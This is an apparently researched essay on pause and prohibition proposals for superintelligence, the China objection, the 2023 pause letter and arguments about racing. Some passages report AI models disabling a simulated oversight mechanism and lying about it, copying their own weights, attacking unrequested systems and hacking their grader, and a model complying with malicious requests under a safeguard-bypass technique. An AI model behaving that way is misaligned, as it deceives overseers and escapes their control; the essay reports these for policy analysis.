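# Calls to Pause or Prohibit Superintelligence and the Reply of China Hawks

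## The measures, the camps and what they agree on

In March 2023, an open letter asked AI companies to pause training of their most powerful models. Since then, campaigners, scientists and some politicians have called for a pause in the most advanced AI development or a legal ban on superintelligence. In the United States, much of the resistance comes from China hawks, who see China as the country's main strategic rival and favour confronting it. Many of them take the dangers of AI seriously and support some safety rules, but they object to stopping because they expect China to carry on and take the lead. The dispute intensified after October 2025, when a public statement called for a prohibition on superintelligence, and again in September 2026, when leaders of AI companies began to talk of slowing down.

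### Superintelligence, compute and the fear of losing control

Superintelligence means AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, but Washington also uses the word more loosely. In September 2026 President Trump issued an executive order renaming AI "Super Intelligence" across federal agencies, according to The News International's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'* (2026), and six companies signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) point out in *AISN #83* that the accord's title refers to AI in general. An official who praises "super intelligence" may therefore be referring to ordinary AI, such as chatbots.

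A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Compute is the computing power that developers use to train or run AI. Engineers count it in arithmetic operations (FLOP) or, more roughly, in chips. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026) explains that more compute has meant more capable models for more than a decade. Advanced chips are physical goods that only a few companies can make, so governments can count and withhold them. CSIS's *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* describes the gap in computing resources as almost certainly the largest single advantage the United States has over China. Analysts usually express the resulting lead of the best American models over the best Chinese ones in months. In May 2026 Anthropic, itself an AI developer, put the lead at several months or more, and thought that tighter chip limits and action against the copying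 of American models might extend it to between 12 and 24 months.

Those calling for a pause fear that people could lose control of very capable systems. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses "loss of control" for cases where advanced AI operates outside human control "with no clear path to regaining control". People might lose control gradually by handing over one decision after another, or a system might actively work against its overseers. The second could happen because developers train models on examples and feedback, and a model can learn the wrong lesson from them. In an example from *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. That mistake is harmless in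 a game, but a much more capable system with a wrong goal could have reason to hide the goal and resist being switched off, since it couldn't achieve the goal once it was off.

Researchers have seen fragments of such behaviour in laboratories. Some models, when told to reach a goal "at all costs", disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what they had done. Bengio and colleagues report that experts still disagree widely. Some find human extinction plausible, while others think that AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring would catch the problem. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), Uuk, Koivula and colleagues graded 19 studies and judged loss of control "weakly plausible". That grade reflects the quality of the evidence, much of which comes from artificial settings, rather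 than the probability of losing control. It covers only systems available up to mid-2025.

The worried side has since gained a case from outside the laboratory. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the "grader" that evaluated their performance. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but Amodei worries that a more capable swarm with the same faults could do catastrophic harm. He also worries about recursive self-improvement, in which AI does a growing share of the work of building better AI. He says it has driven much faster progress since about the summer of 2026, and that it could advance faster than developers' ability to understand and control what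 they build.

### The measures from weakest to strongest

Proposals for dealing with these dangers range from publishing a document to banning a technology. They appear here from least to most restrictive for an American developer.

1. Published safety plans. The developer writes down which dangers it looks for and what it will do if it finds them. Twelve companies published or updated such plans in 2025, by the count of Bengio and colleagues, who add that most risk management is still voluntary.
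2. Incident reports. The developer has to tell a public authority when something goes seriously wrong, for instance when its agents break into another company's computers.
3. Required testing. Somebody must test a model for named dangers, usually before release. In June 2026 Amodei asked for mandatory tests covering cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). As the headline indicates, he also wanted the government to be able to stop a model that fails.
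4. Outside audits. Independent inspectors check whether the developer has done what it promised. Audits were among the voluntary commitments in the September 2026 accord, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported. A more intrusive version puts "embedded evaluators" inside the company, with the kind of access that employees have.
5. Licensing. Nobody may train or release a model above some threshold without the government's permission. Under an audit the developer can normally go ahead until an inspector finds a fault; under a licence it has to wait for a yes.
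6. Speed limits. Rules cap how fast capabilities may grow, or how far AI may take over the building of its successors. Company leaders call the general idea pacing, which means slowing the growth of capabilities without stopping it.
7. A pause. Developers stop training more capable models, either for a fixed time or until they meet stated conditions. People can go on using the models that already exist.
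8. A prohibition. The law forbids the development of superintelligence, with or without conditions for lifting the ban.

The order is rough. A licence that officials grant to every applicant restrains a company less than an audit by someone with the power to halt a release. A pause would stop a company from training next year's model, while a prohibition might allow it if the model fell short of superintelligence. Prohibition comes last because it may have no end date. The largest change comes at licensing, because from that point on the developer can no longer decide alone when its work goes ahead.

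Some popular policies don't belong on this scale because they restrain somebody else or serve another purpose. Export controls, which limit sales of advanced chips and related technology to China, mainly restrain Chinese developers. Limits on children's access to chatbots matter a great deal to many conservatives but do little to slow frontier research. A politician who supports "AI safety" or "guardrails" could therefore mean a child-protection rule just as easily as an audit of OpenAI.

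Most of the argument at the federal level is over proposals and promises. In September, Basu (2026) judged in *Washington's AI paralysis* that consensus on federal AI regulation was "almost unimaginable this year".

### Acting alone, on a condition, or together

Which other countries have to act matters as much as the measure itself. Unilateral restraint means that one country slows or stops without a matching commitment from its rivals. A multilateral pause means that several states, including at least the United States and China, agree to pause.

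The conditional pause lies between them, and starts or continues only if a stated condition holds. The condition may be a danger sign, such as a model that evades its overseers during a test. A country could adopt that rule by itself, and would have to stop if the sign appeared, even if its rivals carried on. The condition may instead be a rival's compliance, so that the United States stops if China stops and starts again if China cheats. This second version requires a way to check what happens in Chinese data centres, and a government that accepts it may still refuse the first.

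Countries could adopt any measure on the list jointly or alone. Two countries could agree on a speed limit, for example, and one country could require audits on its own. Companies can also act alone. Anthropic committed itself to embedded evaluators without waiting for its competitors, and Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company would stop building AI if it ever believed that nobody could do so safely.

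The China objection is that China would not hold back if the United States did, and would take the lead. This is an argument against unilateral restraint. The Dispatch quotes Vice President JD Vance asking in May 2025 whether China would pause if America did. Taken literally, the question does not rule out a multilateral pause. Some people who ask it would accept such a pause if they could verify it, and others use China as a reason to refuse any limit.

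### Security hawks, the tech right and the populist right

So many American politicians mention China when they talk about AI that three quite different groups can look like one.

Security hawks fear Chinese power above all. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and Jim Banks, a Republican senator from Indiana, are typical. At a June 2026 event on export controls, Banks said the country must not lose the AI race to its "biggest adversary" (Quaggin, 2026, *US 'superhero', China 'supervillain' in global AI contest*). The group also includes Democrats such as Raja Krishnamoorthi, then his party's top member on the House select committee on China, who told Semafor that the Chinese Communist Party wanted the best chips to modernise its military (*Uncommon bonds*). Hawks also commonly fear surveillance and cyberattacks, though Tech Policy Press' *Who's afraid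 of the PRC* complains that they rarely detail what they expect an AI-equipped China to do.

The tech right, made up of Republicans and investors close to the technology industry, sees regulation as the chief danger. Its best-known figures are David Sacks, formerly the White House "AI czar", and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. According to *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026), the group believes that AI will bring abundance, that rules protect established companies and help China, and that one federal law should override state laws. It therefore uses the China objection as freely as the hawks do, but the two groups disagree about selling chips to China. Sacks and Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, support sales, while hawkish think tanks such as the Hudson Institute and the American Enterprise Institute oppose them, according to The American Conservative's *How AI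 Is Splitting the Right*. Huang argues that America gains if China depends on American-designed chips. In 2025 he persuaded Trump to drop one export ban, a reversal that security experts and former officials from Trump's first term called "a strategic misstep" (Phenomenal World, 2025).

The populist right distrusts large technology companies as well as China, and its main fear is what those companies will do to Americans. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, has asked whether the country will have any accountants, lawyers or truck drivers left. WORLD's *The right's looming war over AI* describes a 2025 speech in which he warned that the AI revolution "only entrenches the power of the people who are already the most powerful". Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, calls the society he sees coming "technofeudalism". Many in this group are religious conservatives who worry about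 families and local communities. They remember factories moving abroad, so they doubt promises that new jobs will replace the old.

One person can belong to two groups. Michael Kratsios, a technology official in Trump's first term who then became an executive at Scale AI, wanted both limits on exports to China and government promotion of American AI abroad, which puts him among both the hawks and the tech right. Amy Kremer, a Republican National Committee member who leads the group Humans First, is a prominent critic of the rapid spread of data centres, but she also wants to ensure that "China doesn't win the AI race", as she said in *Mike Johnson rejects AI moratorium, warns China could win AI race* (2026). Observers sometimes classify the same person differently. Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* counts Senator Ted Cruz of Texas as a friend of the technology billionaires,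 while The American Conservative puts him in a loosely committed middle that includes the overwhelming majority of elected Republicans. That middle usually votes with the tech right but can be persuaded to vote differently.

### What safety advocates and hawks agree on

People who worry mainly about AI and people who worry mainly about China have wanted several of the same things, most clearly limits on chip sales. Safety researchers support these limits partly because they leave fewer actors able to build dangerous systems, and hawks support them because they hold back a rival. Silicon Ranch's *Export Controls Are AI Safety* adds protectionists, who have their own reasons. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) lists chip controls among the few policies that safety advocates, including his own company, had focused on until then. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced a set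 of export control bills in April 2026, according to Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), and Inside AI Policy's *China hawks rally behind House action on tougher export controls* (2026) reported hawkish support for the committee's work. The same month, Dmitri Alperovitch, who chairs the think tank Silverado Policy Accelerator, told the House panel on China that selling the country cutting-edge chips was like "selling rockets to the Soviets during the moon race", in testimony that Bloomberg Law's *Congress Urged to Pass Stricter AI Export Controls Against China* (2026) quotes.

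Both sides also want companies to guard their model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without paying to train it. Better security helps against Chinese spies, the hawks' first concern, and against two dangers that safety advocates add: a thief could strip out the safeguards, and a model might one day copy itself. In one laboratory study that Bengio and colleagues cite, a model moved what it took to be its own weights to new servers when it had the chance.

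Government testing also appeals to both hawks and safety advocates. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, found that a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common technique for getting around safeguards, compared with 8% for American reference models. Anthropic cites the result as evidence that Chinese developers take less care. Hawks value such tests for exposing a rival's weaknesses, while safety advocates see a way to build the public expertise that any stricter rule for American companies would need.

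A pause strains the agreement because it would shorten the American lead if China did not join. Chip controls and better security protect that lead, and testing need not shorten it much. Hawks want the lead for the power it gives the United States over a rival, whereas many safety advocates also see it as extra time for American developers to make their models safe. While both camps were only trying to lengthen the lead, they had little need to agree on its purpose.

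Safety advocates disagree about which measures to support. Amodei wants both speed limits and export controls. In November 2026 he again rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Team Human, a public campaign that began in autumn 2026, demands an international agreement to slow AI down.

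## The 2023 pause letter and the first reply about China

The March 2023 letter came from the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that tries to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale harm. Its staff wrote the text after consulting Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known researchers in AI, and the heads of several AI-focused campaign groups. The letter is dated 22 March but drew wide notice only on 29 March. American politicians began objecting that same day, and their objections centred on China.

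### What the letter asked for

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on "all AI labs" to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, the OpenAI model that powered ChatGPT, for at least six months. The pause had to be public and verifiable and include "all key actors". If the companies couldn't arrange one quickly, the letter called for governments to impose a moratorium. During the pause, people could keep using GPT-4, and developers could keep making existing systems safer and more accurate.

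The signatories' main reason for a pause was that companies were racing to build systems that nobody, including their makers, could understand, predict or reliably control. They asked whether society should let machines spread propaganda, automate away even fulfilling jobs, and eventually outnumber and replace people, and they argued that "unelected tech leaders" should not decide such questions. They also quoted OpenAI, which had written that at some point developers might need independent review before training new systems and might have to agree to limit the growth of compute, and said that point had come.

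The letter called for developers and independent experts to use the six months to write shared safety rules, which outsiders would audit. Any system that followed the rules should be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Meanwhile, policymakers would set up regulators, track large pools of compute, make companies liable for harm and pay for safety research. The letter did not explain how anyone would verify the pause, and it gave no numerical threshold for "more powerful than GPT-4".

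Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories on 29 March, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The Future of Life Institute's copy of 5 May gives 27,565, and the total later passed 30,000. The published sample of prominent names includes Bengio, Russell, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and three researchers at Google's DeepMind, but no chief executive of OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic. It also includes Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the lead drafter of a set of AI principles issued in Beijing, though his signature does not show what his government would do. The early count may be unreliable because the letter leaked before its release and pranksters added false names. The institute said it had since checked the names at the top of the list.

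The letter never mentions China. Its organisers came closest to doing so on 31 March, when the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) addressed whether a pause would let "other countries" catch up. The institute replied that only the largest developers would have to stop, that nobody "wins" by building a powerful system that may be uncontrollable, and that six months was too short for others to catch up.

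That last point holds only if the pause ends on time. The letter asked for *at least* six months, and the institute conceded on the same page that the coordination it wanted would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". Regulators could have continued this work after training resumed, so the pause did not have to last as long as the coordination. But the letter set no end date for a government moratorium, and proof of safety beyond a reasonable doubt could take years. Someone worried about China could fairly ask what would happen after the first six months.

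### Rounds, Schmidt and the first reply

Mike Rounds of South Dakota, the top Republican in the Senate's AI caucus, objected to the letter on 29 March. In Fox News' *Musk's push to halt AI development makes no sense*, he said that unless the Chinese Communist Party was "prepared to show evidence" that it would also pause, the United States would hold itself back for six months while China did not. He called the signatories "really bright people" and said he would like to hear their reasoning.

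Rounds objected to a unilateral pause. He left open a pause that China could be shown to have joined, though he doubted that anyone could enforce one. He also estimated that pausing would lead to a "six months to a year disadvantage". If everything else stayed the same, a six-month pause would create a six-month disadvantage, and Rounds did not explain why it might be longer.

Other members of Congress were divided. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, agreed with Rounds and added that "unscrupulous actors" seeking profit would carry on, as would foreign adversaries. Michael Bennet, a Democratic senator from Colorado, and JD Vance, then a senator from Ohio, thought the industry should be cautious. If Musk, Wozniak and others who knew computing were urging caution, Vance said, "I'm inclined to agree with them." He did not endorse a six-month pause in training, but his position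 still looks odd now because two years later, as vice president, he asked whether China would pause if America did.

Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, put the objection most briefly when he told The Australian Financial Review in early April that a pause would "simply benefit China". Prakash (2023) used the phrase in the headline of *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt doesn't support a 6-month A.I. pause*. Schmidt still thought the concerns about AI were legitimate and perhaps even understated, as PYMNTS (2023) reported. According to the South China Morning Post, he wanted everyone to meet as soon as possible to discuss "appropriate guardrails". His interest in the American lead was unsurprising, since he chaired the Special Competitive Studies Project, which worked to strengthen American competitiveness in AI. Many China hawks have since taken the same position.

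### The hearing of April 2023

Rounds brought up the letter again on 19 April, at a hearing of the Senate Armed Services Committee's cybersecurity subcommittee on military uses of AI, and put his point more strongly. According to the official transcript, *Hearing to Receive Testimony on the State of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he called a pause the "greater risk", arguing that near-peer competitors could leap ahead in a technology that would decide all future competition between great powers. He asked the witnesses whether other countries would even consider a pause, and what would happen if America slowed down while they carried on. All three witnesses opposed a pause, for quite different reasons.

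Jason Matheny, the president of the research organisation RAND and a former White House official, argued mainly that a verifiable international agreement to pause would be "close to impossible". He also found it unclear how the United States would use the time, and he wanted democracies to keep the lead. He thought safety rules would help them keep it, because allies were looking to America for guidance. The export controls of October 2022 were already delaying China's access to advanced chips.

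Later in the hearing, Matheny said the "strongest argument for a pause" was that American labs needed to fix their cybersecurity before adversaries stole their models. This argument gives China hawks a reason to support a pause. If China can steal each new model, American developers who race ahead are partly working for China, and pausing to improve security might protect the American lead better than another training run would. Matheny did not go on to recommend a pause, but he called for a licensing regime both at the start of the hearing and in his closing remarks.

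Matheny's prepared statement does not mention a pause. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he asked the government to make companies report large projects, and suggested thresholds of more than 1,000 AI chips, 10²⁷ bit operations or 100 billion parameters (weights). He wanted developers and cloud providers to check who their customers were. He also proposed research into controls built into AI chips that would stop anyone from developing a large model without security safeguards. Such controls did not yet exist, and he described the work as a "moon shot". But if they worked, they might ease the problem that made him think a verifiable pause was nearly impossible.

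Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of the defence software company Palantir, doubted that six months would achieve anything. He asked what would be different "in five months and 29 days", apart from having ceded the advantage to the adversary. He thought it was perhaps more important that Chinese AI might become the world's standard. China had said that its generative models must display "socialist characteristics" and must not help to overthrow the state, and he worried that these constraints would spread with the technology. That argument is about who sells AI to the rest of the world, and a six-month halt in *training* would not have stopped American companies from selling GPT-4.

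Josh Lospinoso, who ran Shift5, a weapons-systems cybersecurity company, called a pause "impracticable". He expected that adversaries would keep developing AI and that the United States would have less say over ethical norms, fall behind in cybersecurity and military applications, and see its industry suffer. His written statement, *Testimony by Dr. Josh Lospinoso*, didn't discuss a pause. In it, he argued that the armed forces were decades behind in preparing their weapons for AI and should buy technology that industry already had. Much of that could have gone ahead during the letter's proposed pause, since collecting data from aircraft and detecting intrusions do not require a model larger than GPT-4.

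The witnesses were giving quick replies to a senator who had already stated his own view, and nobody on the panel spoke for the letter. Sankar and Lospinoso also worked for companies that stood to gain from faster military adoption of AI. The witnesses could still be right about China, but none of them estimated how many months ahead the best American models were or how much of that lead a pause would use up. Without those estimates, it's hard to say how much a six-month pause would have mattered.

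Press coverage obscured the differences. Fox News reported that technology experts had warned that a halt would strengthen China and make its AI more likely to become the global standard. The warning about a Chinese standard came from Sankar. The article quoted Matheny on verification and mentioned his support for licensing, but left out what he had called the strongest argument for a pause.

### Objections that did not depend on China

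Some of the complaints would have applied even if China had posed no threat. The one about enforcement is closest to the China objection, and people often confuse the two. The China objection is a prediction that Beijing would not hold back. Matheny's concern was that even if Beijing promised to, Washington would have no reliable way to check. A change in Chinese policy would resolve the China objection, but verification would still require inspectors or technical tools, such as the chip controls he wanted to fund.

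Rounds, Matheny and Sankar all asked what the pause was for. The letter listed tasks for developers, outside experts and policymakers, but it did not specify which had to be finished before training could resume. The institute hoped that the companies would use the pause to agree on how to proceed more safely. It cited as a precedent the 1975 Asilomar conference, where scientists who had halted experiments with recombinant DNA agreed on rules for resuming them. Asilomar shows that researchers can stop and restart, but it is weaker evidence that rival companies would do so with a commercial product.

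Other critics doubted the danger itself, and anyone who thinks it imaginary will see a pause as a waste of time whatever China does. Some thought the letter fed the hype around AI or distracted from present harms such as discrimination and misinformation. The institute replied that it was assuming that AI could eventually match the best humans at almost any task, perhaps sooner than many expected. "Perhaps we, and many others, are wrong about this," it wrote. It also said that it took present harms seriously.

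Dario Amodei made a different objection in hindsight, in a September 2026 essay calling for slower progress. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) summarises his argument that the letter was premature because the models of the time could not act as coherent agents, deceive, manipulate or carry out cyberattacks. Amodei compares studying the dangers of advanced AI on such models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. On this view, a pause in 2023 would have given researchers time when there was little worth researching.

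Amodei's objection has some merit, though he may overstate how harmless the models were. The institute had pointed out in 2023 that, according to OpenAI's documentation, testers could prompt GPT-4 to trick a hired worker into solving a Captcha, the puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. But the testers set up that deception, which is very different from a model deceiving its makers for its own reasons. A more serious weakness is that the objection covers only one use of a pause. Regulators could have hired staff and labs could have improved their security however weak the models were. The objection also weakens as models become capable enough to study, and Amodei thought they had by 2026.

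### Why no pause followed

The letter had no legal force, so a pause depended on the companies or a government, and neither acted. Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who is president of the Future of Life Institute, blamed competition between the companies. In September he told The Guardian (2023) that many corporate leaders had privately told him they wanted a pause, but that they were trapped in a "race to the bottom" and "no company can pause alone". He did not name them, and a chief executive loses nothing by saying such things in private. Still, his explanation fits what happened, and the institute had suspected as much in March.

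The company leaders Tegmark described were in much the same position as the United States in Rounds's account, because each would stop only if its rivals did. But most of the companies were American, and Congress could have passed a law that bound them all at once. The letter's demand for a moratorium was meant for this situation. The senators at the April hearing, however, wanted to regulate AI while its development continued. Eric Schmitt, a Republican from Missouri, told the witnesses that there was "not going to be a pause" and that the only choice was whether to lead.

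By September the organisers were stressing measures other than a pause. The Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) called for registration of large amounts of compute, audits of powerful systems and licences to deploy them. Matheny had proposed similar measures to the Senate in April, although he had rejected a pause. The psychologist Gary Marcus, who had signed the letter, complained that there had been plenty of talk and photo opportunities but "no new laws".

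Tegmark nevertheless considered the letter a success. He told Albergotti (2023), in *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact*, that he had never expected an immediate pause and had mainly wanted people to feel safe discussing one. He had an obvious reason to describe his goal this way after his main demand had failed, but Senate hearings had followed the letter, and Britain was preparing an international summit on AI safety for November.

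In the same interview Tegmark gave a fuller answer on China than the institute had given in March. He called the problem "overhyped" and said that technology lobbyists used it to derail regulation. He argued that China had cracked down on its technology companies harder than America had because the Communist Party feared that one of them might build a superintelligence and overthrow it. He therefore thought that each government should first gain control over its own developers, out of self-interest, and then negotiate with the others, as Washington and Moscow had done over nuclear weapons. Tegmark had a point about the Party's wish for control. But he offered no evidence that Beijing would limit the training of its most capable models, and a government can discipline its technology companies while still wanting them to build the world's best AI.

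## Does unilateral restraint give China the lead?

The witnesses who told the Senate in April 2023 that a pause would help China did not say how many months ahead the United States was. Over the next two years, several writers worked the China objection into a full argument, and others picked it apart. In its strong form it has five premises:

1. China wants superintelligence, or will want it once its leaders grasp what it could do.
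2. China can build it, using its own chips and researchers along with whatever it can buy or steal.
3. China would not stop if the United States did.
4. Whoever builds superintelligence first gains decisive power over everyone else.
5. Chinese possession of that power would be worse than the risk of America building superintelligence before anyone knows how to do so safely.

The case for racing depends on all of these claims. If China doesn't want superintelligence or can't build it, America has nobody to race. If superintelligence brings ordinary advantages rather than decisive ones, a country can recover from coming second. And someone who accepts the other claims may still think that an American system nobody can control is no better than a Chinese one.

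Many hawks hold the milder view that China will gain ground steadily in trade, intelligence and weapons, without any single moment of victory. This view is easier to believe, but it also makes a short pause look less dangerous, because a country that falls behind gradually has time to respond.

### What a pause costs in months

Call the American lead L and the length of the pause P, both in months. If Chinese developers keep their usual pace while the Americans stand still, they gain a month for every month of the pause, and the lead falls to L − P. But some Chinese progress comes from copying American models, for instance through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. If a share s of the follower's progress depends on copying, and the leader stops producing anything new to copy, the follower advances by only (1 − s)P. The lead left after the pause is then

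L − (1 − s)P.

The figures below are an illustration, not a forecast. They assume a six-month pause and compare a 24-month lead with a seven-month lead. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has measured an average gap of seven months between American and Chinese models since 2023.

| Lead before the pause | Lead left if no progress depends on copying (s = 0) | Lead left if half depends on copying (s = 0.5) |
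|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 18 months | 21 months |
| 7 months | 1 month | 4 months |

With a 24-month lead, the value of s hardly matters. With a seven-month lead, it determines whether the United States ends the pause still somewhat ahead or almost level. The 2023 letter set no upper limit on the length of the pause, and a long enough pause would erase the seven-month lead entirely, after seven months if s is 0 and after 14 if s is 0.5.

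The formula probably understates how much of its lead America would lose by pausing. A follower seven months behind still has seven months of American work to copy when the pause begins, so its progress would slow only as that work ran out. In a six-month pause its progress might barely slow, and the true result could be close to the s = 0 column. On the other hand, the formula leaves out anything the Americans might gain from the time. If they used it to stop the theft of their models, China would advance more slowly afterwards. The formula also counts every month equally. If recursive self-improvement takes hold, a month late in development could bring more progress than a year did earlier, and a lead of a few months would be worth far more.

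Amodei made the best-known argument for using a lead over China to work on safety in an early 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about China and technology. Opponents of AI legislation had been saying that if America slowed itself down, China would jump ahead. "That argument is absolutely correct," he said. He proposed widening the lead first. If the United States were two years ahead, it could perhaps spend six months making its own systems safe and still be 18 months ahead. He favoured export controls because they widen the gap by holding China back, whereas widening it through faster American development leaves less time for care. If the two countries were level, he saw no good options, since America would have to fear both unsafe Chinese systems and Chinese domination. He admitted that the plan might be futile.

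Amodei was therefore rejecting a pause from a small lead and defending something like one from a large lead. But America has not had a large lead. Epoch AI's estimates of the gap since 2023 range from four to 14 months. A six-month pause would have left America eight months ahead in the best case and behind in the worst, assuming copying played no part in China's progress. A long lead also doesn't ensure that anyone will use it for safety, because a company two years ahead of China may be two weeks ahead of its nearest American competitor and will feel pressure from that competitor instead. Amodei's answer was that one law could bind all the American companies.

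### The case for winning first

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee who had worked on controlling superintelligent systems, defended the whole chain of premises in *Situational Awareness*, a book-length essay of June 2024. Lawfare noted that he was also raising millions of dollars for an investment fund built on its thesis. The chapter on China, *The Free World Must Prevail*, starts with military power. In the 1991 Gulf War, an American-led coalition with technology 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's destroyed the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 31 tanks and Iraq lost more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner expected billions of automated scientists to make a century of military progress in less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the coalition's lead in 1991. He thought such a lead would defeat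 even a nuclear deterrent, because better sensors could find submarines and swarms of tiny drones could sabotage missiles.

He also thought that China could compete. It could make reasonably good AI chips, and in a decade it had added roughly as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total. American companies guarded their secrets so badly that Chinese spies could steal whatever else it needed. He was less sure that China was already trying. He wrote of what would happen "if and when" the Communist Party recognized the technology's importance, and allowed that it might stifle AI with regulation instead, though he wouldn't count on it. If the Party did win, he feared a dictatorship that nobody could overthrow, because its robot soldiers and police would not join a coup.

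Aschenbrenner thought the United States might need to delay by six months at the critical moment to check that it could trust its systems. He wanted the country to have a lead of about two years so that it could "cash in" part of that lead, and he thought a two-month lead would leave no margin for safety. He dismissed a treaty as "fanciful" because either side could break out of it and win before the other caught up. He argued that the United States should first make its victory certain and then offer China a share of the benefits in return for accepting rules.

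The plan would be hard for a government to carry out. After racing for years because every month might be decisive, it would have to give up six months near the end, when by Aschenbrenner's account each one matters most. The Gulf War comparison shows what a lead of decades can do on a battlefield, but it doesn't show that superintelligence would produce such a lead in a year or two, which is the point in dispute.

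### Tegmark and the race nobody wins

Tegmark, whose institute had organised the 2023 letter, replied in *The Hopium Wars* (2024). He argued mainly against the "entente" strategy, Amodei's name for a coalition of democracies that would scale up AI quickly, deny chips to its adversaries and use its advantage to win them over. Tegmark called this a "suicide race". He argued that the winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser, but that both sides lose as soon as either builds a system nobody can control.

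This argument attacks the fourth premise, because a government gains no power from a machine that doesn't obey it. It depends on Tegmark's belief that companies will build human-level AI before anyone works out how to control it. He considered a solution in time "highly unlikely" and challenged his opponents to publish a plan. If they don't produce a convincing one, that would justify serious worry, but it wouldn't show that control is impossible. He noted that Amodei and Aschenbrenner accepted that very capable AI could take over, and merely predicted that they would keep control.

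As an alternative, Tegmark proposed that each country allow "tool AI", meaning systems that people can control, and approve more general systems only once their makers could give numerical safety guarantees. He expected China to do this in its own interest, just as countries regulate medicines and aircraft without waiting for their rivals. If he is right, China might stop even without a treaty, contrary to the third premise. But the comparison is too favorable to his argument, because a country that approves a bad drug mostly harms its own patients, and it doesn't usually fear that a rival will gain a military advantage by approving a drug sooner.

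Tegmark's essay makes a strong argument against trying to win the race but a weaker one for stopping alone, because it doesn't solve the practical problem hawks raise. If a Chinese superintelligence would destroy everyone, an American decision to stop doesn't protect Americans unless China stops too. One reader commented beneath the essay that the winning move was "agreement", not "not to play".

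Other critics focused on how American racing might affect China. Political scientists speak of a security dilemma when a state arms to protect itself, its rival sees this as a threat and arms in turn, and both end up less safe. On this view, America may be partly responsible for China's desire for superintelligence and its refusal to stop. *Against Aschenbrenner*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Aschenbrenner's national-security story makes the dangerous world it describes more likely. That is plausible for a race to superintelligence, which in 2024 Aschenbrenner didn't think China had fully joined. But it can't fully explain Chinese ambition because, as Anthropic points out, Beijing launched its large programmes to build up a chip industry years before the American export controls.

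### The Manhattan Trap

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) tries to rebut the argument from its own premises. It accepts that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and know this. It then considers what a rational rival would do.

A decisive advantage would have to overcome nuclear weapons, so China would see an American project close to success as a threat to its survival, and might attack data centres or chip factories before the project could finish. A limited strike, perhaps a cyberattack, could look safer than waiting. China could also steal the work and keep pace if American security were weak, but perfect security would give it a reason to attack. It might hold off if it thought it could still win, but then the race would be close and leave no time for safety work.

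Katzke and Futerman argue that the same assumptions imply two further dangers. A decisive advantage requires a very sudden leap in capability, because other states could keep up or intervene if it rose slowly, and developers are most likely to lose control during a sudden leap. If they did keep control, the few people in charge of the system would have the same overwhelming advantage over other Americans as over China, so a race meant to protect democracy from Beijing could end democracy in the United States.

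This is a serious problem for Aschenbrenner, who expected a strong temptation to strike first. It matters much less for a hawk with the milder view. Katzke and Futerman make this point when they distinguish a race to superintelligence from the more common American aim of staying ahead in technology generally. Anthropic also describes a continuing contest for advantage and rejects the idea of a race with a finish line. Anyone who holds that position avoids the problem, but can no longer claim that a few months' delay could decide the contest permanently.

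Katzke and Futerman also think that superintelligence is so dangerous to its own builders that the two countries face a "trust dilemma", in which each would hold back if it were confident that the other would. In their example, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so neither has a reason to keep a promise to hold back.

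With those numbers, a government should hold back if it thinks its rival has a better than one in nine chance of doing the same. (If p is that chance, holding back is worth 10p on average and racing is worth 1 + p.) A hawk can reject the numbers. If winning alone is worth 12 rather than 2, racing is always better and the prisoner's dilemma returns. Even on Katzke and Futerman's numbers, a government that is sure its rival will race should race too. Their model therefore supports the objection to unilateral restraint when China is very unlikely to reciprocate, but it undermines the further claim that no agreement could hold.

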